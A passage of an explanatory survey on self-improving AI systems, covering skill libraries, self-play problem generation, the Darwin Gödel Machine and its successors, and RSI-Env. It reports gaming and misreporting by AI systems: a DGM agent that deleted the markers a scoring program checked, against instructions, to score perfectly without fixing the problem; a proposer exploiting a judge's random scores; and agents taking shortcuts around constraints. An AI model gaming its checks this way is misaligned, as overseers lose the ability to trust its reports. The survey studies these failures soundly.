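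Some agents fill their libraries with skills too specific to reuse. In *ContinualSkillBench*, the older model GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. GPT-4o tended to save a separate skill for each task instead of combining several experiences into a general procedure. The number of skills in a library is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has learned.

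Entries can also be false from the start or become outdated. ASPIRE's verification should catch many false entries, but it checks each skill only once, when the skill enters the library. NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, the project's website, acknowledges that entries may become stale, redundant, too specific or misleading as the library grows. Agents outside robotics that keep notes have similar problems. For example, the memory files of Eko, an agent without an assigned goal, came to contain false beliefs.

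New advice can interfere with old lessons too. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested self-improving agents on six games. Some rewrote their own code, but one, ACE, kept a playbook of written advice. ACE improved on new examples of all six games at the difficulty it had practised, but when it replayed examples it had already met, it scored lower than on its first attempt in four of the six games. Some of the differences were small enough to be chance, but an agent that reliably kept what it had learned should have done better on the replays.

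An agent's memory can keep growing after its discoveries have slowed. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tests agents in Outer Wilds, a game in which the world resets every 22 minutes and only the player's knowledge carries over. Over eight rounds, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 24 to 44 correct answers on 164 questions about the game. The evidence it cited supported 59% to 68% of its final correct answers, depending on which model judged them. The agent found no new clues in the game's log after the third round, although its memory grew from 618 to 1,046 records and it kept reaching new places.

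At the end of the run, the agent couldn't answer any of the 10 questions about how to do something, such as getting past an electrical barrier. It had stored many facts about the world, but few procedures that would have helped it progress. This was a single run with an unreliable controller, so the agent may have failed to learn some procedures because it couldn't carry out the actions involved.

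Lu and colleagues suggest retesting old skills, removing bad ones and ranking the rest by their relevance to the task. PowerPlay similarly checked every change against its earlier tasks, but those tasks ran in a small simulation. Each full check of a library of 1,000 robot skills would take at least 1,000 trials, and on real robots someone would have to reset the scene between trials.

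## Language models that write their own training problems

A skill library gives an agent more to look up but leaves its model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, but it needs a supply of problems with answers that a program can check, and people have written most of those. In 2025 two groups of researchers had language models write the problems too. A model in the role of proposer writes them, and a model in the role of solver trains on them. This resembles the game between Alice and Bob, except that a proposer can write a problem it can't solve, while Alice had to carry out each task before setting it.

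### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to both write and solve problems about short Python programs. Each program comes with an input and an output, and each problem hides one of the three. For example, if the program returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, the model might be given the program and the input [3, 1, 3, 2] and have to find the output, 2.

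- In a deduction problem, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In an abduction problem, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. Here [2, 5] would do as well as the original list.
- In an induction problem, it sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs. It has to write a program that also works on the other half.

A round of training goes like this:

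1. Propose. The model reads some of its earlier programs and writes a different one, with an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Validate. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a banned package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise Python's output becomes the correct answer, so the model never marks its own work.
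3. Estimate difficulty. The model attempts the problem several times as solver.
4. Solve. The model attempts a batch of valid problems, and Python checks its answers.
5. Update. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights for both roles at once.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer earns −1 if its program fails validation. Otherwise its reward depends on the solver's success rate s in step 3:

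proposer's reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

As in the walker's training, the algorithm then compares each reward with an average. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly it reinforces or discourages an attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Absolute Zero keeps six averages, one for each combination of role and problem type, so it doesn't compare an induction answer with answers to easier deduction problems.

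### Why the problems should be of medium difficulty

Many similar systems use an algorithm called GRPO, which calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward for attempts at the same problem from that attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a solver makes eight attempts, and two earn 1 while six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. If the solver's success rate is p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 85% at p = 0.02 but only 0.8% at p = 0.5.

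Because Absolute Zero uses broader averages, it still adjusts the weights after eight failed attempts. But the adjustment only makes those attempts less likely, without providing an example of what would have worked.

Absolute Zero's proposer earns the most, on average, from problems that are hard but not almost impossible. Unlike the learnability score, its reward of 1 − s is largest when s is barely above zero, but almost impossible problems usually produce no successes, and then the proposer earns nothing. If each problem gets eight attempts and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26 and is only 0.13 at p = 0.02.

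### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the Python check. They started with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. The system trains one copy while holding the other fixed, then swaps. To get a label for each question, it asks the solver several times and treats the most common answer as correct. If m is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the challenger earns:

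1 − 2|m − ½|

With eight attempts, the reward is 1 when four answers agree, 0.5 when six agree and 0 when all eight agree. A further penalty discourages repeated questions. The solver then trains with GRPO to match the majority answers.

Agreement is only a substitute for correctness. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A majority vote of nine attempts picks the right answer 73% of the time. On a harder question, where the solver is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 27% of the time, and training usually reinforces the mistake. Labels therefore become less accurate as the challenger learns to write harder questions. The challenger's reward also peaks when half the attempts disagree with the label, which is a good reason to doubt the label.

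*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero to train agents that use tools, raises another objection to the challenger's reward. The reward measures how confused the solver is, but a confusing problem may teach the solver nothing about using tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

### Gains in mathematics and code

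The table compares Absolute Zero with two models that other researchers trained on problems supplied by people. The three models started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Human-curated problems | Code average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | – | 56.6% | 23.9% |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% |
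| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3% | 33.5% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% |

Absolute Zero had the best combined average of any model in the comparison, although several models trained on mathematics problems did better at mathematics. More surprisingly, practice on programs alone raised its mathematics score by 15 points, whereas models trained on coding problems supplied by people gained 0.65 points on average.

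"Zero data" describes only the self-play stage of training. The model had already learned from vast amounts of human writing and code, and people chose the three types of problem. Self-play may partly have brought out abilities the model already had. Starting from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues reached a combined average of 46.8%, almost identical to the 46.7% of the instruction-tuned version that Qwen's developers released.

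Training the proposer also contributed less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general model still rose from 39.8% to 45.4%. This was four-fifths of the full gain, even though the proposer had not been rewarded for getting the difficulty right. For R-Zero the share is about half, according to the scores on its project page, which average tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

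| Stage | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.1 | 34.5 |
| Solver trained with an untrained challenger | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 34.9 | 38.5 |
| R-Zero, round 3 | 34.6 | 38.7 |

### Early peaks

Most of R-Zero's improvement came in the first round, and the smaller model's average fell by 0.3 points in the third. A drop that small would mean little by itself, but other researchers have seen the same pattern. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted both methods to train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With both methods, the agents improved for two rounds and stalled from the third.

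Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write trivial problems resembling f(x) = x. Wrong labels can't explain this, because the labels come from Python. The rewards may encourage it, since the proposer earns 0 for a trivial program but loses a point for an ambitious one that crashes. Valid programs are also stored as examples for later proposals, even if they earned nothing, so trivial problems can lead to more trivial ones.

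In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains from self-improvement carry over to harder problems. They collected 88 difficult exercises from 11 physics textbooks and 90 problems from physics and astronomy olympiads. They kept only problems that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had failed to solve in eight attempts, plus 15 exercises that it had solved once. R-Zero was the only proposer-solver loop among the seven methods they tried on this model, and it didn't use the textbooks. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions based on its mistakes, did best overall.

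| Qwen3-8B, eight attempts | Textbook questions | Olympiad questions | Complete olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 56% | 0% |
| R-Zero | 39% | 58% | 4% |
| GEPA | 44% | 59% | 7% |

The first two columns count the separate parts of each problem. Gains on textbook questions hardly carried over to the olympiads. Even the last column may overstate the methods' gains, because the starting score of 0% results from how the researchers selected the problems. With eight new attempts, the unchanged model might also have solved a few.

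Chen and colleagues also gave the untrained model written guidance based on the textbooks. The model then solved every olympiad problem, and they conclude that the methods leave most of the textbooks' value unused. This comparison is too demanding because a stronger model wrote the guidance after reading the solutions. The guidance listed the ideas to use and their order, and finding these is often the hard part of an olympiad problem. The researchers also kept only problems for which the guidance worked. When a different model wrote the guidance, the success rate was 62%.

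Longer training didn't help R-Zero, whose textbook score peaked and then declined during a run of 614 GPU hours. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, R-Zero reduced the textbook score from 14% to 11%.

Some results suggest that larger models do better. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 to a 7-billion one and 13.2 to a 14-billion one. The two larger models were still improving on their own types of problem after 200 training steps, by which point the smallest seemed to have levelled off. R-Zero's 8-billion-parameter model was also still improving slowly in the third round. All these models are small by current standards, and such short runs can't show whether a larger model would avoid the plateau or only reach it later. Chen and colleagues tested a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.7, but only with methods that change its instructions or skills, so the result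 isn't evidence about self-play.

### Learnable information

Liu and colleagues argue that a self-training loop keeps improving only if its problems contain more and more for the model to learn. They describe a self-training model as having three roles: a proposer, a solver, and a verifier that supplies the training signal. Absolute Zero uses Python as the verifier, while R-Zero uses a majority vote among the solver's own answers.

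Liu and colleagues argue that a model can learn from problems it wrote itself because many problems are easier to write than to solve. For example, a proposer can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233 and then set the problem of finding its factors. The proposer already has the answer, but the solver has to find a method. Abduction problems have the same structure, because it is easier to run a program than to work out which input produced an output. Practice on such problems can therefore teach a model to do something it couldn't do before, even without new facts.

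They measure what there is to learn with a quantity called epiplexity. It depends on the learner, which has a limited number of parameters and limited computing time. Among all the models P within those limits, one looks for the P that minimises:

(length of P) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X))

Here X is the data and P is the model. The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, including the patterns it has learned, and the second is the number needed to encode what it can't predict. Epiplexity is the first term for the best P. It is low for a long string of "ababab", because a tiny model predicts the string perfectly, and for a record of coin flips, because no model can do better than a tiny one. A varied collection of working programs has higher epiplexity.

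Finding the best P is impractical, so Liu and colleagues train a model on the data and add up its improvement on each token:

Σ (loss on the token at first sight − loss on it after training)

A token that takes 5 bits to encode at first and 2 bits after training adds 3 bits to the total. A coin flip takes 1 bit both times and adds nothing, unless the model memorises the result. The total resembles Schmidhuber's reward for better predictions, applied to a whole dataset.

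In their first experiment, proposers of different strengths wrote problems of Absolute Zero's three types. Stronger proposers produced more learnable information, and induction problems contained far more of it than the other types. As the solver got larger, the measured amount rose and then fell, which they attribute to large models memorising the data instead of finding patterns in it. In the second experiment, they ran self-play for several rounds. Learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the proposer's problems collapsed into a few patterns.

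This fits the argument but doesn't establish the "only" in the title. The experiments were small and included no loop in which learnable information kept rising, so the fluctuations could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Liu and colleagues also accept that learnable information may not be useful for any task. For instance, an agent could learn the grammar of an invented language that few people would need it to speak.

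They propose three remedies but didn't test them:

1. Keep the roles in step. As the solver improves, use it to improve the proposer and verifier, for instance by turning its better solutions into new problems.
2. Increase capacity. Give the model more parameters or more time to reason as its problems become richer.
3. Look for outside information. Let the solver's failures determine which documents to retrieve, and write new problems from them.

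The third remedy most directly addresses the limits of a closed loop, but it is hard to build because the model has to detect gaps in its knowledge and work out what to search for.

### Outside checks and self-judgement

Search agents already bring in outside information. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains them with a proposer-solver loop, and they match or beat strong agents trained on questions from people. Checking their answers is harder than checking a program's output, because an exact-match test may reject "the US" when the stored answer is "United States". Sun and colleagues found that agents learned more when a language model judged their answers than when a program looked for matching text.

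A model that writes questions can also learn to exploit errors in a judging model's scores. In Sun and colleagues' system, one model acts as the proposer, which writes questions, the solver, which answers them, and the judge, which scores the answers. The proposer's reward is the entropy of the judge's scores, which is highest when half the answers pass. When the researchers skipped the judge's training, the proposer was writing extremely hard or unsolvable questions by the third cycle. The judge scored answers to these questions almost at random, which produced high entropy. The proposer therefore received high rewards for useless questions, and the solver stopped improving.

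Training the judge as well delayed the plateau. Final performance rose further when the researchers gave the judge real data equal to 1% of the training set for a conventional search agent. This suggests that a few reliable answers can help a lot, though the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. *J-Zero* (2026) also trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver.

*S³Gym* (2026) tested more directly whether models can judge their own actions. Seven models played seven text-based games and estimated the reward for each of their moves, about 116,000 moves in all, without seeing the true scores. In a variant of chess, they correctly judged whether a move had earned any reward only 50% of the time. In Snake they were right 88% of the time, but most moves in Snake earn nothing, so a model that always guessed zero would also look accurate.

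Better judgement didn't lead to better play either. Across all the games, the correlation between the accuracy of a model's judgements and how much it improved next was −0.01. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on moves it had judged itself. Its score in a game about trust rose from 0 to a peak of 30, but its score in a version of Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 and stayed there.

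### When a simulator rewards wrong answers

An outside check can still produce a bad training signal. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a physics simulator to train an 8-billion-parameter model that interprets video. In both, the model writes a program that sets up a scene, such as a ball flying towards some walls, and the simulator calculates what happens.

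The naive version ran each scene once and asked for a quantity such as the ball's starting speed. It gave partial credit for close answers to avoid long runs of zero rewards. When predicting what would happen next, the model averaged 0.37 out of 1 without giving any exactly correct answers in 100 rounds. When asked about starting conditions, it often answered that the object had been at rest.

Partial credit also distorted the proposer's reward, which was 1 − 2|a − ½|, where a is the solver's average score. If every answer is wrong but earns half credit, a is 0.5 and the proposer gets the maximum reward, as if the problem were of ideal difficulty.

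PhysEvolve instead runs many scenes more than once, removing an object each time, and turns the results into multiple-choice questions. A question might be which wall to remove so that the ball lands in a pit. The simulator determines the one correct option, and the solver sees only a video of the original scene.

| Test | Before training | Naive self-play | PhysEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysBench, all questions | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.5% |
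| PhysBench, throwing | 46.1% | 45.9% | 54.9% |
| CausalPhys, real videos | 53.9% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| ContPhy, all questions | 37.1% | 37.4% | 39.5% |
| ContPhy, getting an object into a pit | 20.0% | 25.6% | 44.4% |

PhysEvolve's largest gains are on questions like those it trained on. The pit questions are still a fair test of transfer, since ContPhy uses fluids, ropes and cloth, while PhysEvolve had trained only on rigid objects. Its overall gains are small, and the naive version did better on real videos. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

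The experiment also complicates the finding that the proposer's training matters little. When Hu and colleagues stopped training the proposer, the score on CausalPhys fell to 15%, largely because only 26% of the answers were in a format the scoring program could read. The same change had lowered Absolute Zero's score by 1.4 points.

### Goals without a verifier

A reliable verifier gives the solver labels that don't depend on its own answers, and gives the proposer an accurate measure of how hard a problem is. But it doesn't ensure that the problems are worth solving, since Python can confirm a trivial result like f(7) = 7 as easily as an interesting one. It also checks only the answer, not the reasoning. A Llama model trained with Absolute Zero once wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that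 such systems still need human oversight.

Researchers are applying the loop to longer tasks. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores an environment and combines subtasks into longer and longer sequences as the solver improves. The system discards any task whose completion it can't verify and gives the proposer no reward for it. This keeps the labels accurate but limits practice to goals that a program can score, the kind that bounded task suites already measure.

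Few of the plant-disease researcher's goals would pass that filter. A program for measuring rust in photographs would, because the researcher can compare its results with careful hand counts. The researcher can also check whether a field test changes what farmers do, but only after a growing season, and eight seasons is too long for a loop that needs eight attempts at each problem. The researcher can't check whether the test was the best use of the year, because nobody will know what the rejected projects would have produced.

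## Systems that redesign themselves and choose what to improve

Absolute Zero's model writes its own practice problems, but Zhao and colleagues chose the problem types, the rewards and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The last of the six skills, changing how one learns, means changing parts like these.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed leaving nearly all such choices to an algorithm. Most researchers, Clune observed, look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time. A deliberately incomplete list in the paper has more than 50 of them, including attention, memory and planning. Someone would eventually have to find the right version of each block and combine them all, although blocks that work well separately can fail together. An AI-generating algorithm would learn both the blocks and their combination. It needs three parts:

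1. Learning architectures. The algorithm searches for the structure of the neural network, such as its layers and how they connect.
2. Learning the learning algorithms. It searches for the rules by which the network improves, including how it explores and how it adjusts its weights.
3. Generating environments. It creates the worlds and tasks in which the network learns. Clune considered this part the hardest and least studied, and POET was a first attempt at it.

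Clune gave two main reasons to expect this to work. First, in computer vision, programs that learned what to look for had replaced hand-designed ones, and by 2019 automatic search had found some of the best network architectures. Second, evolution produced humans, which proves that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence. But evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and nobody knows how much of that a simplified version could save. Clune thought this route would probably reach general AI before the manual one, but was highly uncertain.

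The later development of language models fits neither description well. People designed a fairly simple architecture and training objective, and the models learned most of the rest from human writing. Since then, work on AI-generating algorithms has mostly started from these models instead of from scratch, and used them to invent the other parts. In 2024, for example, Sakana AI and its university partners used a language model to discover a new training algorithm, DiscoPOP. In the systems below, people still supply the starting model, decide what counts as progress and control most of the search.

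### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. For most real changes, nobody can produce such a proof. An extra testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent, for instance, but it could confuse the agent on some projects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. (Jenny Zhang, who led this work, also led OMNI.)

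Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent. The agent consists of a language model and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model's weights never change, so an agent that modifies itself is modifying its harness. The DGM keeps an archive of agents and repeats this cycle:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
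2. Diagnose a weakness. A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. Edit the code. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Store the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

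The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5)))

Here a is the agent's score, as a fraction of tasks solved, and n is its number of working offspring. The table shows an imaginary archive of three agents.

| Agent | Score | Working offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
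| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

B is the most likely parent even though A scores higher, because the DGM has already produced four working variants of A. C keeps a small chance of being chosen because it could still lead to better agents. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

The DGM ran for 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real Python projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Luck probably explains part of the gap between 38% and 30.7%, because the highest score among many agents on a small test is usually inflated by chance.

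Many of the changes were ones an engineer might have made. One let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Another had it attempt a task several times and ask a model to pick the best solution.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with parts removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
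| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the DGM hardly improved, because a bad edit made all later progress harder. Self-modification mattered less, since the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, almost two-thirds of the full gain, when the starting agent made every edit. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from trying many designs and archiving them. The rest may come from better agents making better edits. In the full DGM, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the edits. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where its score averaged 40.7%.

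Some of the harness improvements also helped other models, but others did little for models the agent hadn't evolved with. The best SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When the researchers switched it to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. The best Polyglot agent had evolved with an OpenAI model, and its improvements added only about one point with either Claude model.

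In a separate experiment, the DGM gamed its measure of success. The researchers wanted agents to stop inventing the results of tools they hadn't used, and a scoring program checked the agents' logs for signs of this. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers that the scoring program relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Another agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they found that gaming was more common when it wasn't hidden. Selecting agents by score doesn't distinguish a real improvement from a way around the test, so somebody still has to look at what changed.

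### Editing the improver

The DGM can't change its rule for choosing parents or the procedure that turns a failure into a request for a new feature, both of which people designed. It also depends on a convenient match between its task and its method, since an agent that gets better at fixing code may also get better at editing its own, while getting better at writing poetry probably wouldn't help it do so.

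*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure part of the code that an agent can edit. Each hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both. Hyperagents matched the DGM's gains on Polyglot. They also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, where the original DGM had done poorly without customisation. Some hyperagents changed their own improvement procedure, for instance by adding a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

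To test whether these changes were useful elsewhere, the researchers had hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics work on improving at grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics. They produced better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent. This is better evidence of learning to improve than the DGM's coding scores, because the hyperagents couldn't have succeeded just by being good at the original tasks. But people still chose the tasks and the scoring, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The researchers say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

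Other successors search the archive differently. According to Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses promising branches by how well an agent's descendants perform. This makes sense because an agent can be good at coding tasks but bad at producing better agents. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) base edits on more than one failure. An agent can combine evidence from its attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch. The researchers prove that this speeds up the search in a model where the effects of separate changes add up. Real changes to a harness often interact, so the proof is only a rough guide.

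*DarwinX* (2026) has some of the highest scores. It accepts a new harness only if the system can solve more tasks with it and still solve those it solved before. It gained about 17 points on average across four benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests practical command-line work, it gained 7.7 points with the same model, reaching 83.2%. With a stronger model, it reached 84.7%. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who created the Evo-Bench benchmark for harness improvement, warn that existing evaluations fail to separate the effect of a better harness from that of a stronger model. The 7.7-point gain is therefore more informative about the harness than the 84.7% score, because the model stayed the same.

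More computation doesn't guarantee further gains. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tracks individual abilities as agents revise their skills, and finds that the main bottleneck is evaluating candidate changes. The DGM and DarwinX use benchmarks with reliable scoring for much of this evaluation, but an agent without such a benchmark has to judge the changes itself.

### Choosing what to improve

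The DGM proposes many of its own subgoals, such as a better editing tool, but its benchmark determines whether they were worthwhile. An agent with only a general aim must choose its own score, so it has to propose a goal, judge its worth and decide how to check success. It might need to do none of this if it were given a score. For example, "become a better programmer" could mean fixing bugs faster, writing safer code or explaining code to beginners, and each needs a different test. With a poor test, the agent could improve its score for weeks without getting better at what its user wanted.

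*Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this harder problem. The benchmark is unrelated to NVIDIA's robot system of the same name. The agent receives a broad aim in words, similar to "become a better physicist". It has to interpret the aim, choose training data, decide how to change its weights or harness, and create its own tests of progress. The researchers then evaluate the result on 520 hidden, expert-written questions covering six aims.

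The agents routinely completed rounds of training and harness editing, but changes to the weights rarely improved results on the hidden questions, and the gains were unstable. The best harness an agent produced did worse than the human-engineered Qwen-Agent. When the aim was vague, the agents spent more of their effort working out what it meant.

Wu and colleagues found that agents often trained on data that didn't suit the aim and relied on narrow tests of their own. Improvements on those tests then failed to carry over to the hidden questions. Some of this could be a difference of interpretation, since an agent's idea of a better physicist might be reasonable but not covered by the experts' questions. But that wouldn't explain why further search and training sometimes erased earlier improvements on those questions, so the agents evidently also had trouble recognising when to stop.

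### RSI-Env

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied how much an agent had to decide for itself. The agent was Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, running in a minimal harness. It had up to ten rounds of three hours each to edit the harness, write training data and train the model. After each accepted change, the new version continued the work, using notes and files from earlier rounds. A separate controller accepted any new version that ran properly, whether or not it was better, and kept the final tests out of the agent's reach.

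The researchers gave the agent three kinds of instruction:

- Open: improve in any direction, without losing existing abilities.
- Directed: improve reasoning, knowledge or the use of tools.
- Guided: improve on a named benchmark, with the option of requesting scores during the run.

In the open and directed runs, the agent received no benchmark names or scores. Afterwards, Qu and colleagues tested it on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2026), short factual questions (SimpleQA) and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent had three attempts at each question and task. The Terminal-Bench column gives the share of tasks it solved at least once, and the other columns give its average accuracy.

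| Instruction | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Open | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Directed: reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Directed: knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |
| Directed: use of tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Guided, a separate run for each benchmark | – | 60.0% | 18.0% | 65.6% |

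With the open instruction, the agent made one lasting change in nearly 29 hours, to its harness. It then answered about 16 more of the 198 science questions correctly but 24 fewer of the 500 factual ones. Both differences are probably too large to be due to chance, whereas it solved only one more of the 30 mathematics problems. The agent found a useful improvement without anyone giving it a score to raise, but it failed to follow the instruction to preserve its other abilities, perhaps because its own tests didn't cover them.

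In the directed runs, the agent always improved on at least one benchmark related to its goal, but did worse on others. The knowledge run is the clearest case of one improvement following another. A change to the harness raised the SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88%. However, its science score ended 12 points lower than it started.

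Access to benchmark scores helped less than one might expect. The guided run, which had this access, did best on Terminal-Bench, scoring 18% compared with 14.6% for the tool-use run and 9% for the open run. In mathematics, it beat the open and reasoning runs but did worse than the knowledge and tool-use runs, neither of which was aimed at mathematics. On SimpleQA, the guided agent finished 16 points below its starting score, a drop it should have been able to avoid by measuring its progress regularly. Measurements used up part of each round's budget, so the agent may have made too few, or it may have misread the results. Either way, the agent could fail badly even when it was given a score, so choosing one was not its only difficulty.

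Qu and colleagues also had stronger models improve the same small agent from outside. In the open setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the science score to 70.7% and the mathematics score to 60%, but lowered the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol lowered all four. Each had 30 hours, but Astra stopped after seven and Sol after little more than one, and neither changed the agent's model weights in any open or directed run. Their results may reflect when they chose to stop more than what they could have achieved, but stopping when they did was still a failure to judge whether the work was finished. Each of the 12 open and directed runs, including those with outside improvers, lowered at least one of the four scores.

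The paper reports only one run for each combination of instruction and improver, so some of the differences may not appear again in repeat runs. The four tests also can't detect every kind of improvement. If the agent had decided to become a better translator and succeeded, its scores might not have changed.

### What researchers and companies expect

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. Studies have not yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey names feedback quality, interactions between changes and independent testing as the main constraints. RSI-Env appeared later, and its losses on untargeted benchmarks fit this assessment. Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*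 (2026), recommends checking whether the benefits of a change last and compound over an agent's working life, which a single benchmark gain can't show.

Companies are nevertheless building on the idea. Sakana AI, which helped develop the DGM, has opened a laboratory in Tokyo for "redesigning the AI development process itself with AI", which it aims to do with modest computing power. The company also lists failures from its own work, including self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints.

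Clune co-founded another company, Recursive, and writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* of losing sleep over whether to do this work. In its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Recursive expects the fastest path to superintelligence to come from "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the company's first published system and reports record results on three benchmarks, two for training language models and one for writing fast code for graphics chips. The system proposes ideas, runs experiments and uses the results to choose what to try next, but it is less open-ended than the algorithms in the announcement because it works "for a target objective".

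## What language-model agents do when given no goal

Qu and colleagues' open instruction in RSI-Env let an agent choose what to improve but still required it to improve something. Other researchers have removed even that requirement, or tried to. An agent can seem to have no goal in three situations. A designer may have chosen a goal and hidden it, so the agent has to work it out. A person may tell the agent to invent its own tasks, which makes inventing tasks the assignment. Or nobody may ask the agent for anything. An agent that does well in one of these situations may do badly in another, because finding someone else's goal takes different skills from starting something unasked.

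### Finding a hidden goal

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based puzzle games. Players get no rules and no stated goal. In the game cd82, for example, they have to discover that the goal is to copy a pattern shown in the corner, and that they can do this by turning a container to the right angle and dipping it in paint. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

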